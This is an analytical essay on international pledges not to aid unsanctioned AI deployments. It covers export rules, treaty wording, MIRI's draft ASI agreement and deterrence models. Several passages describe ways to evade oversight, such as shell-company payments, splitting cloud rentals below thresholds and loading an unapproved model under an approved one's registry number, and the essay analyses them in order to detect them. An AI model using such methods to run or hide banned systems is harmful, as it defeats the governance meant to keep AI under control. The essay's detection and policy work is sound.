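# Multilateral pledges not to assist unsanctioned AI deployments, and how covert support could be detected

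## What would be promised, and what governments have agreed so far

A non-assistance pledge on AI is a promise by states, or by companies that build AI, not to help anyone run an AI system that an agreed authority has not approved. Help includes chips, computing time, copies of trained models, money, staff and shelter. States have made comparable promises about foreign civil wars and nuclear weapons programmes. On AI, no multilateral pledge of exactly this kind appears to be in force. The nearest text is a clause in a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. Two practical problems are whether anyone can believe such a promise without an inspectorate to check compliance, and how outsiders could find secret help and trace it to whoever gave it.

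An invented case shows what a pledge would have to cover. Several states agree that a joint authority must approve the most capable AI systems before anyone runs them. The authority rejects one system, but a group of engineers obtains it and runs it anyway, on chips rented in a data centre in a country with few relevant rules. A government that signed the agreement pays the rent through a trading company, which is the only customer the data centre's owner knows of.

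The engineers are carrying out an *unsanctioned deployment*, which means running an AI system that the authority named in an agreement has not approved or has forbidden. The rent is *assistance*, which means anything supplied that makes such a deployment possible or easier. It is also *covert support*, which means assistance where the giver hides either the assistance or its own part in it. Here the government hides only its own part, and the rent appears as an ordinary line in the data centre's accounts.

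*Monitoring* is any gathering of evidence about whether the parties keep an agreement. Almost anyone can do it, including a spy agency with satellites, a journalist, or a chip maker that checks on its customers. A *verification body* is a standing organisation with a mandate to do that work, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has for nuclear material. An agreement can have plenty of monitoring without a verification body. *Attribution* means showing who is behind an act, to a stated standard of proof. A technician in a data centre might prove that a banned system is running there without knowing that a government is paying for it.

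Much of the rental arrangement in this case has a real precedent. Until November 2026, American export controls on advanced AI chips applied to shipments. *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's newer chips could rent time on them in Southeast Asia, and *BIS Interim Final Rule* (A&O Shearman, 2026) describes the same gap. One company that attracted attention, Singapore-based Megaspeed, runs data centres in Malaysia and bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. However, no agreed authority had banned an AI system, and nobody in The Tech Portal's account accuses a government of secretly paying for the rentals.

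### Not deploying, not assisting, and stopping others from assisting

The government in the invented case pays for the banned system but never runs it, so it would not break a promise that covered only its own deployment of unapproved AI. A promise not to assist would forbid the payment, but it binds only the state. If a private bank lent the engineers the money without any official knowing, the state would have broken neither promise. To cover such loans, the state must also promise to stop its own citizens and firms from assisting.

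A pledge not to help could mean that a government will not deploy unsanctioned AI itself, will not assist others who do, or will restrain its firms from helping. A government keeps the first two promises by refraining from action, but the third requires a licensing law, checks on customers, and officials to enforce both. The differences also affect how a breach is proved. To prove covert state assistance, an accuser must connect a hidden act to a government, whereas a claim that a government failed to restrain its firms can start from laws, licences and prosecutions, which are mostly public. The accused state can still answer that it tried and that one firm evaded its controls.

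The obvious way for a government to disguise covert support is to pay through a trading company and present the company as a private offender that it failed to catch. If the government has promised only not to assist, this may well be enough to escape blame. If it has also promised to police its firms, it has to answer for the trading company whoever owns it, so there is less need to prove that the government was behind the payments. A pledge without this duty is probably much weaker than it looks.

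In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a detailed example of restraint on firms by issuing an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide large amounts of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds two details relevant to the invented case. The rule covers access through an intermediary, and it can later apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for such a customer.

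To address wilful ignorance, BIS also treats a supplier as knowing of a forbidden use if a data centre will not disclose enough about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Commerce Department intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists import restrictions among the possible responses.

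None of this is a pledge, because the United States acted alone, aimed the rule at companies from named countries rather than at any particular AI system, and promised nothing to other governments. It can also reverse such rules alone, and the same document repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 chip-export regulation that BIS had never enforced. A January 2026 US rule in the Federal Register comes a little closer to a two-sided arrangement, since it allows certain chip sales to China only if the recipient screens its users to prevent unauthorised remote access. But the buyer accepts that condition so that the sale can be licensed, and the Chinese state takes on no obligation.

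### Forms of support and the traces they leave

Rent is only one way to help. The forms differ a good deal in what an outsider could hope to see.

| Form of support | What the supporter does | Physical trace | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sells, gives or smuggles processors | Strong: crates, servers, serial numbers | Customs papers, sales records |
| Cloud access | Pays for, or grants, time on chips already in place | Strong at the data centre, none at the supporter's end | Contracts, login records, payments |
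| Model weights | Sends a copy of the numbers that make up a trained model | Almost none | Network logs, resemblance between models |
| Money | Funds the operator, directly or through a front | None, unless it is cash | Bank records, company registers |
| People | Lends engineers or lets them go | Weak: travel, presence on site | Visas, payrolls, messages |
| Hosting | Provides a building, electricity and cooling on its own soil | Strong: construction, power lines, waste heat | Utility bills, land records |
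| Diplomatic cover | Blocks inquiries, denies access, votes against action | None | Public votes and refusals |

Chips are the easiest to follow because they are physical objects. The American government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch diversion, as The Tech Portal mentions. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Both measures could help to find the data centre in the invented case, but neither would identify the government paying for it, because that government ships nothing and uses no electricity. Cloud access leaves a large trace in the country that hosts the data centre, not in the one that pays for it. BIS has used paperwork about customers and owners, rather than sensors, to address rented computing, and it is hard to see another way to do it.

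Unlike the other forms of assistance, diplomatic cover happens in public. A state that refuses to let investigators in may be protecting an unsanctioned deployment, or it may be protecting trade secrets or its own pride. Negotiators would have to decide whether such a refusal counts as assistance. If it does not, a host country can shelter a deployment and still claim to have given no assistance.

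### Why running a model is a different problem from training one

Developers train a model once, by adjusting its weights over an enormous body of text and other data. Anyone who has the finished weights can then run it. Proposals to control AI through computing power often focus on training, because it needs so many chips in one place or a few closely connected places for months. A pledge about deployment has to cover much smaller numbers of chips.

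A rough calculation shows how much smaller. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) for each token, or word fragment, of training data. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens the total is about 6*ND*. A model with a trillion parameters and ten trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the training run takes roughly 4,800 chip-years, or 17,000 chips running for a hundred days.

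To run the finished model, an operator mainly needs enough memory to hold it. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen chips can store the model. Two ordinary servers with eight chips each, about a thousandth of the hardware used to train it, can store it with some room left for working memory.

The same numbers can be set against the American rule. BIS drew its line at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is about 750 H100s according to the TechCrunch figure that The Vanguard USA cites. On 750 chips the training run above would take more than six years. Yet those chips could run over forty copies of the finished model side by side. A threshold that is a serious obstacle to training a large model from scratch can leave a great deal of deployment underneath it. (Where the threshold for *detection* lies is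 a separate matter.)

This argument applies mainly to small deployments. Two servers can support a small group of users or run a modest number of automated agents. A service for millions of people, or a very large population of agents, needs far more chips and would be harder to hide. How much small deployments matter depends on what the banned system can do with little hardware, which governments cannot settle in advance through a general pledge.

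Transferring weights also differs from transferring chips because the giver keeps its own copy. A terabyte of weights fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A government that changes its mind can stop paying rent or recall its engineers, but it cannot take back weights, because the recipient may have copied them any number of times. A non-assistance pledge therefore has to prevent the first transfer of weights. If a developer has already published a model's weights for anyone to download, the pledge can only restrict other forms of support.

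### What the United States, China and others have agreed

Three recent understandings between governments are related to this subject: a dialogue and incident channel between the United States and China, the outcome of the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and a declaration on military AI. None of them, as published or reported, contains a duty not to assist unsanctioned AI deployments.

The last official US–China talks on AI before this year took place in May 2024. In Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to start a new dialogue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). At their September summit in Washington, the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*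 (The Korea Times, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. They also agreed on a bilateral channel for incidents, but the White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what either side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

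China's account of the September talks comes closest to the language of a pledge. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in this account, Xi told Trump the two sides can jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The remark describes what they could do together but doesn't oblige either side to refuse anything to anyone.

Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that the incident channel would first require both governments to have domestic rules making AI companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for passing those reports on. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. The channel makes sense for such accidents, since both governments may want to prevent a misunderstanding. It would be less useful against covert support, because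 the government that knows about the support wants to hide it. The other government could use the channel to ask about it, but only after discovering something itself.

The Shenzhen meeting took place on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover testing advanced models before release and ways to keep humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA noted that he did not say in his prepared remarks whether the incident channel was working yet.

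What came out of the meeting depends on who is describing it:

- In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes from the Xinhua news agency, Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.
- Bessent announced an agreement on military AI the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him in two versions. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes; in the other, "no major military operation" should start without a human, which is a good deal narrower.
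- Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Even the wider of Bessent's two versions concerns only what the United States and China do with their own forces. Either could help another country automate its military decisions without contradicting anything he described.

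The declaration on military AI dates from earlier in 2026 and has more signatories, but they do not include the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed up to its 20 principles, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The principles reportedly cover human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Signatories would also share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", an exception broad enough to cover most of what a monitor would want to know. The declaration is non-binding, but some governments still disliked endorsing policies this concrete, said Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a vaguer blueprint at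 the earlier summits in 2023 and 2024. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones who observe them.

Governments also have plenty of places to negotiate. In the summer of 2026, the G7 discussed frontier AI at Évian, and all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The White House accord that AI companies signed in September is voluntary and concerns the companies' own controls.

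A harder obstacle is that somebody must decide which deployments are unsanctioned. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, insisted after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in a statement that Stan quotes. This administration is plainly unwilling to accept an international licensing authority for AI. Two governments could instead agree on a short list of uses that both forbid and promise not to help anyone else pursue. The Shenzhen understanding already suggests a first entry, an AI system that can launch a major military operation on its own. The two governments would still have to define "major" and add the promise about third countries, which neither has yet made.

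## How treaties and draft AI agreements forbid assistance

If the United States and China promised not to help third countries pursue a forbidden use of AI, they could copy wording from existing weapons treaties. For more than fifty years, states have promised not to help others obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The clauses are similar, but differences of a few words determine whether a promise covers help to a company or help from a private citizen.

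### Four texts on weapons of mass destruction

The table compares three treaty clauses with Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004 and which binds every UN member.

| Text | Who has the duty | Help it covers | Private persons | Checks on this duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Article I | Five nuclear-weapon states | Transfer of weapons to anyone; any assistance to a non-nuclear-weapon state | Only as recipients of a transfer | None |
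| Biological Weapons Convention, Article III | Every party | Transfer to anyone; any assistance to states or international organisations | Only as recipients of a transfer, on a literal reading | No inspectors; complaints go to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I(1)(d) | Every party | Any assistance to anyone | Yes, as recipients, and as helpers through national law | Inspection on request, which no state has ever used |
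| Resolution 1540 | Every UN member | Any support to non-state actors seeking these weapons | Yes, as recipients, and as helpers through national law | A committee reads states' reports |

Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), bans both transfers and assistance. The ban on transfers applies to "any recipient whatsoever", so a nuclear power that handed a warhead to an insurgent group would break it. The ban on assistance is narrower, because it covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. The treaty counts a state as nuclear-armed only if it exploded a device before 1967. Pakistan first tested in 1998 and therefore counts as non-nuclear, so China's nuclear exports to it raise an Article I question.

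The non-nuclear states, which are the majority, make no matching promise not to assist others. Under Article II, they promise not to build nuclear weapons, receive them or seek help with making them. Under Article III, every party also agrees not to supply fissile material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear state for peaceful purposes unless international safeguards apply. A non-nuclear state that secretly paid for a neighbour's bomb would be supplying neither the material nor the equipment, and would not clearly break any article.

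Nobody verifies compliance with Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency verify the obligations of non-nuclear states, so they work in the countries that might receive help. They may find foreign components there, but they have no mandate to examine what a nuclear-armed government supplies. An AI agreement that put inspectors only in data centres would have the same weakness.

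The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extends the duty to every party. Article III, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, again forbids transfers to any recipient, but its ban on assistance mentions only "any State, group of States or international organizations". Teaching an armed group to grow anthrax, without supplying any, seems to fall outside that wording. The parties evidently don't want that result, since their review conferences have declared that Article III covers recipients at every level, including sub-national ones. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* likewise paraphrases the duty as one not to assist "anyone". It would be safer to put "anyone" in the treaty itself.

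Article IV, according to the same UNODA page, requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development, production or possession of biological weapons on its territory or under its control. That list omits assistance, so Article IV may not cover a citizen who sends money to a foreign programme. The convention also has no verification body. Kazakhstan (2024) proposed a draft statute for an agency that would carry out verification tasks and help the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use of biological weapons.

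The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the widest wording of the three treaties. The text on PacLII, a legal database, requires each party never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids states to do. India's authority for the convention, NACWC, confirms in *Information About the Convention* that the recipient may be an individual, a group or another state.

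Article VII of the convention requires each party to ban people and companies on its territory from the same conduct, and to apply its criminal law to its own nationals wherever they are. Pakistan's ordinance, which Derechos reproduces, words the assistance clause so that "no person" may assist "any other person". A private lender who finances a chemical weapon therefore breaks the law even if his government didn't know about the loan.

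Checks under this convention are stronger on paper. Parties declare their chemical weapons and production plants and destroy or convert them, according to the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the convention. Any party can also request a challenge inspection over any possible breach, including a breach of the assistance clause. This is a short-notice visit to a suspect site in another party's territory. But inspectors look for chemicals and equipment, and there may be little of either to find when a government gives only money or advice.

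The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 nearly three months after A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, admitted on television to passing nuclear technology abroad. His network had relied on private traders and manufacturers, whom the treaties barely covered. The resolution forbids states to give any form of support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also outlaw such attempts, as well as assisting or financing them, and control exports and related services such as transport and finance. A Security Council committee reviews states' reports on their laws but does not investigate particular breaches.

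The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone who is not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A government that secretly owns the front company it pays could therefore argue that the company is not a non-state actor. But it would have to admit the ownership to make that argument, which few governments would want to do.

The best wording for an AI pledge would probably combine the chemical convention's ban on assisting "anyone" with the resolution's explicit duty to outlaw private financing. Drafters would still have to decide what a helper must have known for the assistance to be prohibited, since none of these four provisions mentions knowledge.

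### What a state must know before it shares the blame

The general rule on helping another state to break the law is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has treated Article 16 as customary law, which binds states without any signature. A state is responsible under Article 16 if its conduct meets four conditions:

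1. **It helps another state to commit a wrongful act.** The help can take many forms. The ILC's commentary mentions financing the act and providing an essential facility, which for AI would include a data centre.
2. **It knows the circumstances of the act.** It does not have to know that the act is illegal. The commentary goes further than the article and requires that the helper intended to facilitate the act, a requirement that international lawyers still argue about.
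3. **Its help contributes significantly.** The act has to take place, but it could have been possible without the help.
4. **The act would also be wrongful if the helper did it.** A state that never accepted a rule is not responsible for helping someone else to break it.

Under a new AI agreement, Article 16 adds something only when both the assisting and the deploying government have accepted the ban. If a government outside the agreement pays for a member's unsanctioned deployment, the fourth condition is not met, because the deployment would not be wrongful if the outsider carried it out. The payment is therefore not wrongful under Article 16. If a member pays for an outsider's deployment, the outsider breaks no promise, so there is no wrongful act to assist.

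The second condition is hard to prove, as the ICJ's 2007 judgment in *Bosnia v. Serbia* shows. Serbia had given money and military support to the Bosnian Serb forces that carried out the Srebrenica genocide. The court did not hold Serbia complicit, because the evidence did not establish that its leaders clearly knew of the genocide when they supplied the aid. But it did hold that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide, which applies even if a state only should normally have been aware of a serious danger. This lower standard of knowledge is a strong reason to add a duty of prevention to any promise not to assist.

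Article 16 also has a gap where covert support is most likely, because it covers only help to another *state*. Companies and armed groups that a government supports usually have no treaty obligation to break. The government would be responsible for their conduct only if they were acting for it, for example on its instructions.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ considered American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that training, arming, equipping and financing them broke the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. It also held that arming and training the rebels was a use of force, but that funding them alone was not. The court did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' own abuses, because it had no proof that American officials had effective control of the operations in which the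 abuses took place.

The judgment therefore makes the help itself unlawful, so an accuser does not have to show that the government directed how the recipient used it. But the rule protects a state against coercion by another state. If the engineers in the invented case used their AI system to attack a neighbouring country's power grid, the government that pays their rent would probably have broken the rule in *Nicaragua*. The rule would not cover commercial work or scientific research, however dangerous the system was, because no state would be coerced. The ruling also had little immediate effect on American policy. The United States rejected it and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

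A pledge on AI can close these gaps by making assistance itself a breach, no matter who receives it or whether the recipient has broken any rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention already does most of this for chemical weapons.

### MIRI's draft for artificial superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

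Under Article I, a party may not develop or deploy ASI, or seek to. It must also prevent "such development" on its territory, but that phrase leaves out deployment by private firms. A party must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other parties to stop ASI development in countries outside the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* explains that this does not oblige members to enforce the ban on outsiders. Even so, a member that gave a host country diplomatic cover by blocking reasonable pressure on it could breach the duty to "not impede" such measures.

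The draft also requires the parties to assume that anyone who develops AI beyond the agreed limits without authorisation is aiming for ASI, so an accuser does not have to show what the developers intended to build.

The duty not to assist is in Article VIII, which restricts research. Parties must not assist, encourage or share prohibited research. The examples cover funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and arranging collaboration. Scher and colleagues had in mind projects split across countries, such as a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who operates chips in a third. Each government must then prevent the part of the project within its own jurisdiction, and cannot use the other two countries' involvement as an excuse.

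MIRI describes this duty more broadly than the clause supports. In a post on countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI claims that the obligations "travel with people and organizations" and that neither parties nor "their persons" may fund, teach, equip or "otherwise enable" banned research anywhere. Researchers who move to a non-member country to continue such work risk arrest. The clause itself binds only the parties and does not contain "otherwise enable", although its list of examples is open-ended.

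Article VIII also requires each party to prevent prohibited research by any entity "within its jurisdiction", and the reading of that phrase determines whether the duty follows a researcher abroad. A state can claim jurisdiction over its citizens anywhere, or only over people on its territory. If a member chose the narrower reading, an engineer could take a job in a non-member country without committing an offence at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this ambiguity by explicitly covering nationals abroad, and a similar sentence would fix the draft. Scher and colleagues also suggest that parties might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to people who deliberately try to build ASI.

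These gaps are understandable in a first attempt. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains almost the same clause forbidding assistance and acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

#### Research and training before deployment

The do-not-assist duty covers only research, which is the bigger problem for a pledge about deployment. The restricted topics are better methods for training general-purpose AI, training methods that work outside monitored sites, advances in chip manufacturing, and better chip designs. A government that pays to run an existing model for customer service or propaganda supports none of this research. The duty would apply only if the model itself was doing prohibited research.

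The hardware limits are also based on training. The draft requires governments to declare and monitor any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues chose this number partly because 16 chips would need about two years to reach the level at which the draft bans training altogether. The limit is generous for deployment, because the trillion-parameter model in the earlier calculation fits on two eight-chip servers with exactly 16 H100s and could therefore run in an undeclared building without breaking the limit. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

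Larger deployments would use monitored chips, but inspectors would check that nobody is using the chips for prohibited training. Outsiders may rent these chips remotely from data centres in member countries, though Scher and colleagues mention an optional ban on remote access for non-members. They also accept that people will keep using powerful models whose weights are already public, and try only to prevent large modifications to them.

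They chose this emphasis because, they argue, verifying that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. They also judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of ASI much by themselves. They accept that if a model can do serious harm simply by running, controls must also cover its use, and that these controls would be more invasive. A pledge on unsanctioned deployments starts from this harder case, because it assumes that a model worth banning already exists.

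#### How far the draft relies on verification

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to trust each other's word, so their draft provides for inspectors at declared sites, chip tracking, interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and a technical body to coordinate the work. The clause forbidding assistance is one sentence in this system, and the draft is not evidence that the clause would work alone.

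Verification also has a political limit, because a challenge inspection needs consensus on an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China. On a plain reading, each could block an inspection of itself, although both would keep using their own intelligence services. The earlier version let a majority of a 15-member council within a standing international agency decide. The newer arrangement is probably easier for the two countries to accept, but it is weaker against covert support by either of them.

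*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* recommends export controls on AI hardware and software, with penalties that escalate from sanctions to full economic isolation. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. It relies on a separate verification framework and suggests MIRI's articles on training, chips and research as an example. Penalties for known violations do not reveal covert supporters, so this proposal also needs someone to detect them.

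### A cloud firm that rents chips to a shell company

We can test these clauses on the invented case from the start. Suppose the engineers' three-month-old trading company claims to run a translation service and rents 64 H100s from a cloud firm, enough for four copies of the rejected model. A foreign government pays through an account in another company's name. The cloud firm's government has signed a pledge and knows nothing about this.

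The cloud firm breaks no treaty, because treaties of this kind bind states. Its government is not responsible under Article 16 either, since no official knew and the customer is a company. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would find chips running a finished model, with no prohibited training or research to report. A duty like the one in Resolution 1540 would at least require the host country to have effective laws against financing and assisting such a deployment. The firm's own liability depends on those laws.

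If a law punished only actual knowledge, a firm could escape liability by not asking questions. American export regulations are broader: a person "knows" something if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials can infer this awareness from a deliberate failure to look. Here the cloud firm could see a new company with no record, a large order and a payment from a stranger. These facts do not prove that the model is banned, but a firm that noticed them and did not ask questions would struggle to claim ignorance. The November rule on remote access already applies similar reasoning to chip suppliers.

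A stricter law could punish a firm that *should* have known. This standard is closer to the test for preventing genocide in the Bosnian case, and a violation is easier to prove because a court can compare the firm's checks with those of a careful competitor. It also places a heavier burden on honest firms. An AI pledge could reasonably apply this standard to large rentals and the high-probability standard to the rest.

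Before renting out the chips, the firm should have asked:

- Which people or governments ultimately own and control the customer?
- Who is paying, and why is it someone other than the customer?
- Which model will run, where did its weights come from, and has the authority approved it?
- Who will log in, and from which countries?
- Does a translation service of this size need 64 chips?

The question about approval is the most useful if the authority publishes a register, because the firm could then check an entry instead of judging how dangerous a model is. The customer could still give the number of an approved model and load a different one. Cloud firms usually collect some information about how customers use their chips, but they cannot easily tell one large language model from another without looking at the customer's software or data.

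Splitting the order would also defeat many checks. Copies of a finished model can run separately, so the trading company could rent 16 chips from each of four firms and lose very little. Each order would be far below the roughly 750 H100s at which the American rule begins. A law on deployment would therefore have to make cloud firms share customer records with a regulator, who could add up rentals by ultimate owner.

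If the customer produced convincing forgeries and the firm checked them properly, the firm should not be liable under either standard. The foreign government has no such defence, since it knew what it was paying for. But proving that it paid is difficult, and the cloud firm's payment records may be the best place to start. A pledge should therefore require firms to keep those records after the rental ends.

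## Models and laboratory experiments on promises without inspectors

Payment records can help prove who supported a banned system, but only if somebody looks for them. Without an inspectorate to do this, a government will keep its promise only if it expects to lose more from being discovered than it would gain from helping secretly. Simple algebra shows when this is likely. Experimenters have also tested part of this reasoning in games that students and villagers played for small sums of money.

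### When a repeated promise enforces itself

Suppose that each year a pledge holds is worth *c* to a member, because the other members also refrain from helping. A member that secretly supports an unsanctioned deployment gains an extra *g* that year. The other members discover the support with probability *p*, and if they do, the pledge collapses permanently. Members discount the future, so a benefit next year counts for only δ times as much as the same benefit now.

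An honest member can expect a total of

c + δc + δ²c + … = c / (1 − δ).

If it cheats for one year and then returns to honesty, it gains *g* immediately but keeps the later benefits only if nobody discovers the support:

c + g + δ(1 − p)c / (1 − δ).

The promise enforces itself if honesty pays at least as well, which is the case when

g / c ≤ δp / (1 − δ).

A member that plans to cheat every year faces the same choice each year, so the limit does not change.

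With δ = 0.9, the future years of the pledge are together worth 9*c*. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent a year, a member that cheats loses 0.9*c* on average. The promise therefore holds as long as secret support gains the member no more than 90 per cent of what the pledge is worth to it in a year. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent, the limit falls to 18 per cent. These probabilities are illustrations, not measured detection rates.

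The value of δ must reflect both a government's patience and the chance that the pledge will stop mattering for some unrelated reason, which is a real possibility when the technology changes every few months. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that new methods make the pledge pointless, δ drops from 0.9 to 0.72. With detection still at 10 per cent, the limit then drops from 0.9 to about 0.26.

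So far, investigators sometimes miss a guilty member but never accuse an honest one. That is too generous for a non-assistance pledge, because a private smuggler can look very much like a government's front company. Let *q* be the chance each year that the others wrongly blame an honest member, and let *p* be the chance that they blame a guilty one. Even an honest member now expects the pledge to collapse eventually, so its total value *V* satisfies

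V = c + δ(1 − q)V, which gives V = c / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

Cheating for a year raises the risk of collapse from *q* to *p*. This costs δ(p − q)V on average, and the promise holds when

g / c ≤ δ(p − q) / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

With *p* at 10 per cent and *q* at 5 per cent, the limit is about 0.31, roughly a third of its value without false alarms. Half of the deterrent disappears because honest members run half the risk that guilty ones do. The limit falls further because a false accusation ends the pledge after only 20 years on average, so members have less to lose.

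The table gives the largest gain from cheating, as a share of *c*, at which the promise still holds when δ = 0.9.

| Chance of blaming a guilty member | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.08 | None |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 1.80 | 1.57 | 0.93 |

When detection is rare, even a few false alarms sharply lower the limit. In the middle row, cutting false alarms from 5 per cent to 1 per cent more than doubles the limit without catching more offenders. A careful standard of attribution may therefore help a pledge with no verification body as much as more satellites would.

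### Breaches with a lasting payoff

The calculation assumes that the gain from cheating ends when the cheating ends. This is reasonable for rent but wrong for model weights, which the giver cannot take back.

Suppose a transfer brings the giver a benefit of *b* every year, whether or not the others find out. With δ = 0.9, these benefits are worth 10*b* in total. If investigators have only one opportunity to detect the transfer, with a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected penalty is still 0.9*c*. The promise then holds only if *b* is below 9 per cent of *c*, a tenth of the earlier limit.

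Evidence that survives makes a large difference. If investigators have a new 10 per cent chance each year of finding an old log or payment, the expected penalty rises to about 4.7*c* and the limit on *b* rises to 47 per cent. This strengthens the case for requiring firms to keep records.

Secret support is harder to deter when it could bring a decisive advantage. Suppose each year of support has a 10 per cent chance of producing something so valuable that the supporter no longer needs the other members' cooperation, and a 10 per cent chance of being discovered in any year when it fails to do so. A prize worth about 19*c* is then enough to make breaking the promise worthwhile, even if the support brings no other gain. That is less than twice the 10*c* that an honest member expects from keeping the pledge forever. Governments that believe advanced AI could settle a military rivalry might well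 value the prize far more highly.

This danger is greatest when the supporter shares control of the system. A government that only provides money may find that the engineers keep the results, or that the system harms it too. Either possibility reduces what it can expect to gain from helping, so a promise not to assist could be easier to keep than a promise not to deploy.

### When nobody wants to punish

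In the basic model, the members always abandon the pledge after a discovery. In practice this hurts them too, because they lose the same yearly benefit as the offender. The government that finds the evidence may also prefer to say nothing, particularly if the offender is an ally or a large trading partner. Potential offenders care about the chance of punishment, which is therefore lower than the chance of discovery. If the members act on only three discoveries in ten, the limit at 10 per cent detection falls from 0.9 to 0.27.

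NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, claims that the United States usually behaves this way. In its view, American governments want so much to protect the arms control process that they hesitate to act on other countries' violations, and keep observing agreements long after their opponents have stopped. The institute is deeply sceptical of arms control, and its opinion doesn't show how often violations go unpunished. But the model leaves out the incentive that NIPP describes.

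The need for secrecy gives states another reason not to report cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state that publishes evidence of cheating may weaken other states' willingness to comply or lose its own ability to detect the next case. For example, a spy who reports on a front company is useful only until the company learns of him. Without a verification body to take over the evidence, the government that discovered the cheating bears these risks alone.

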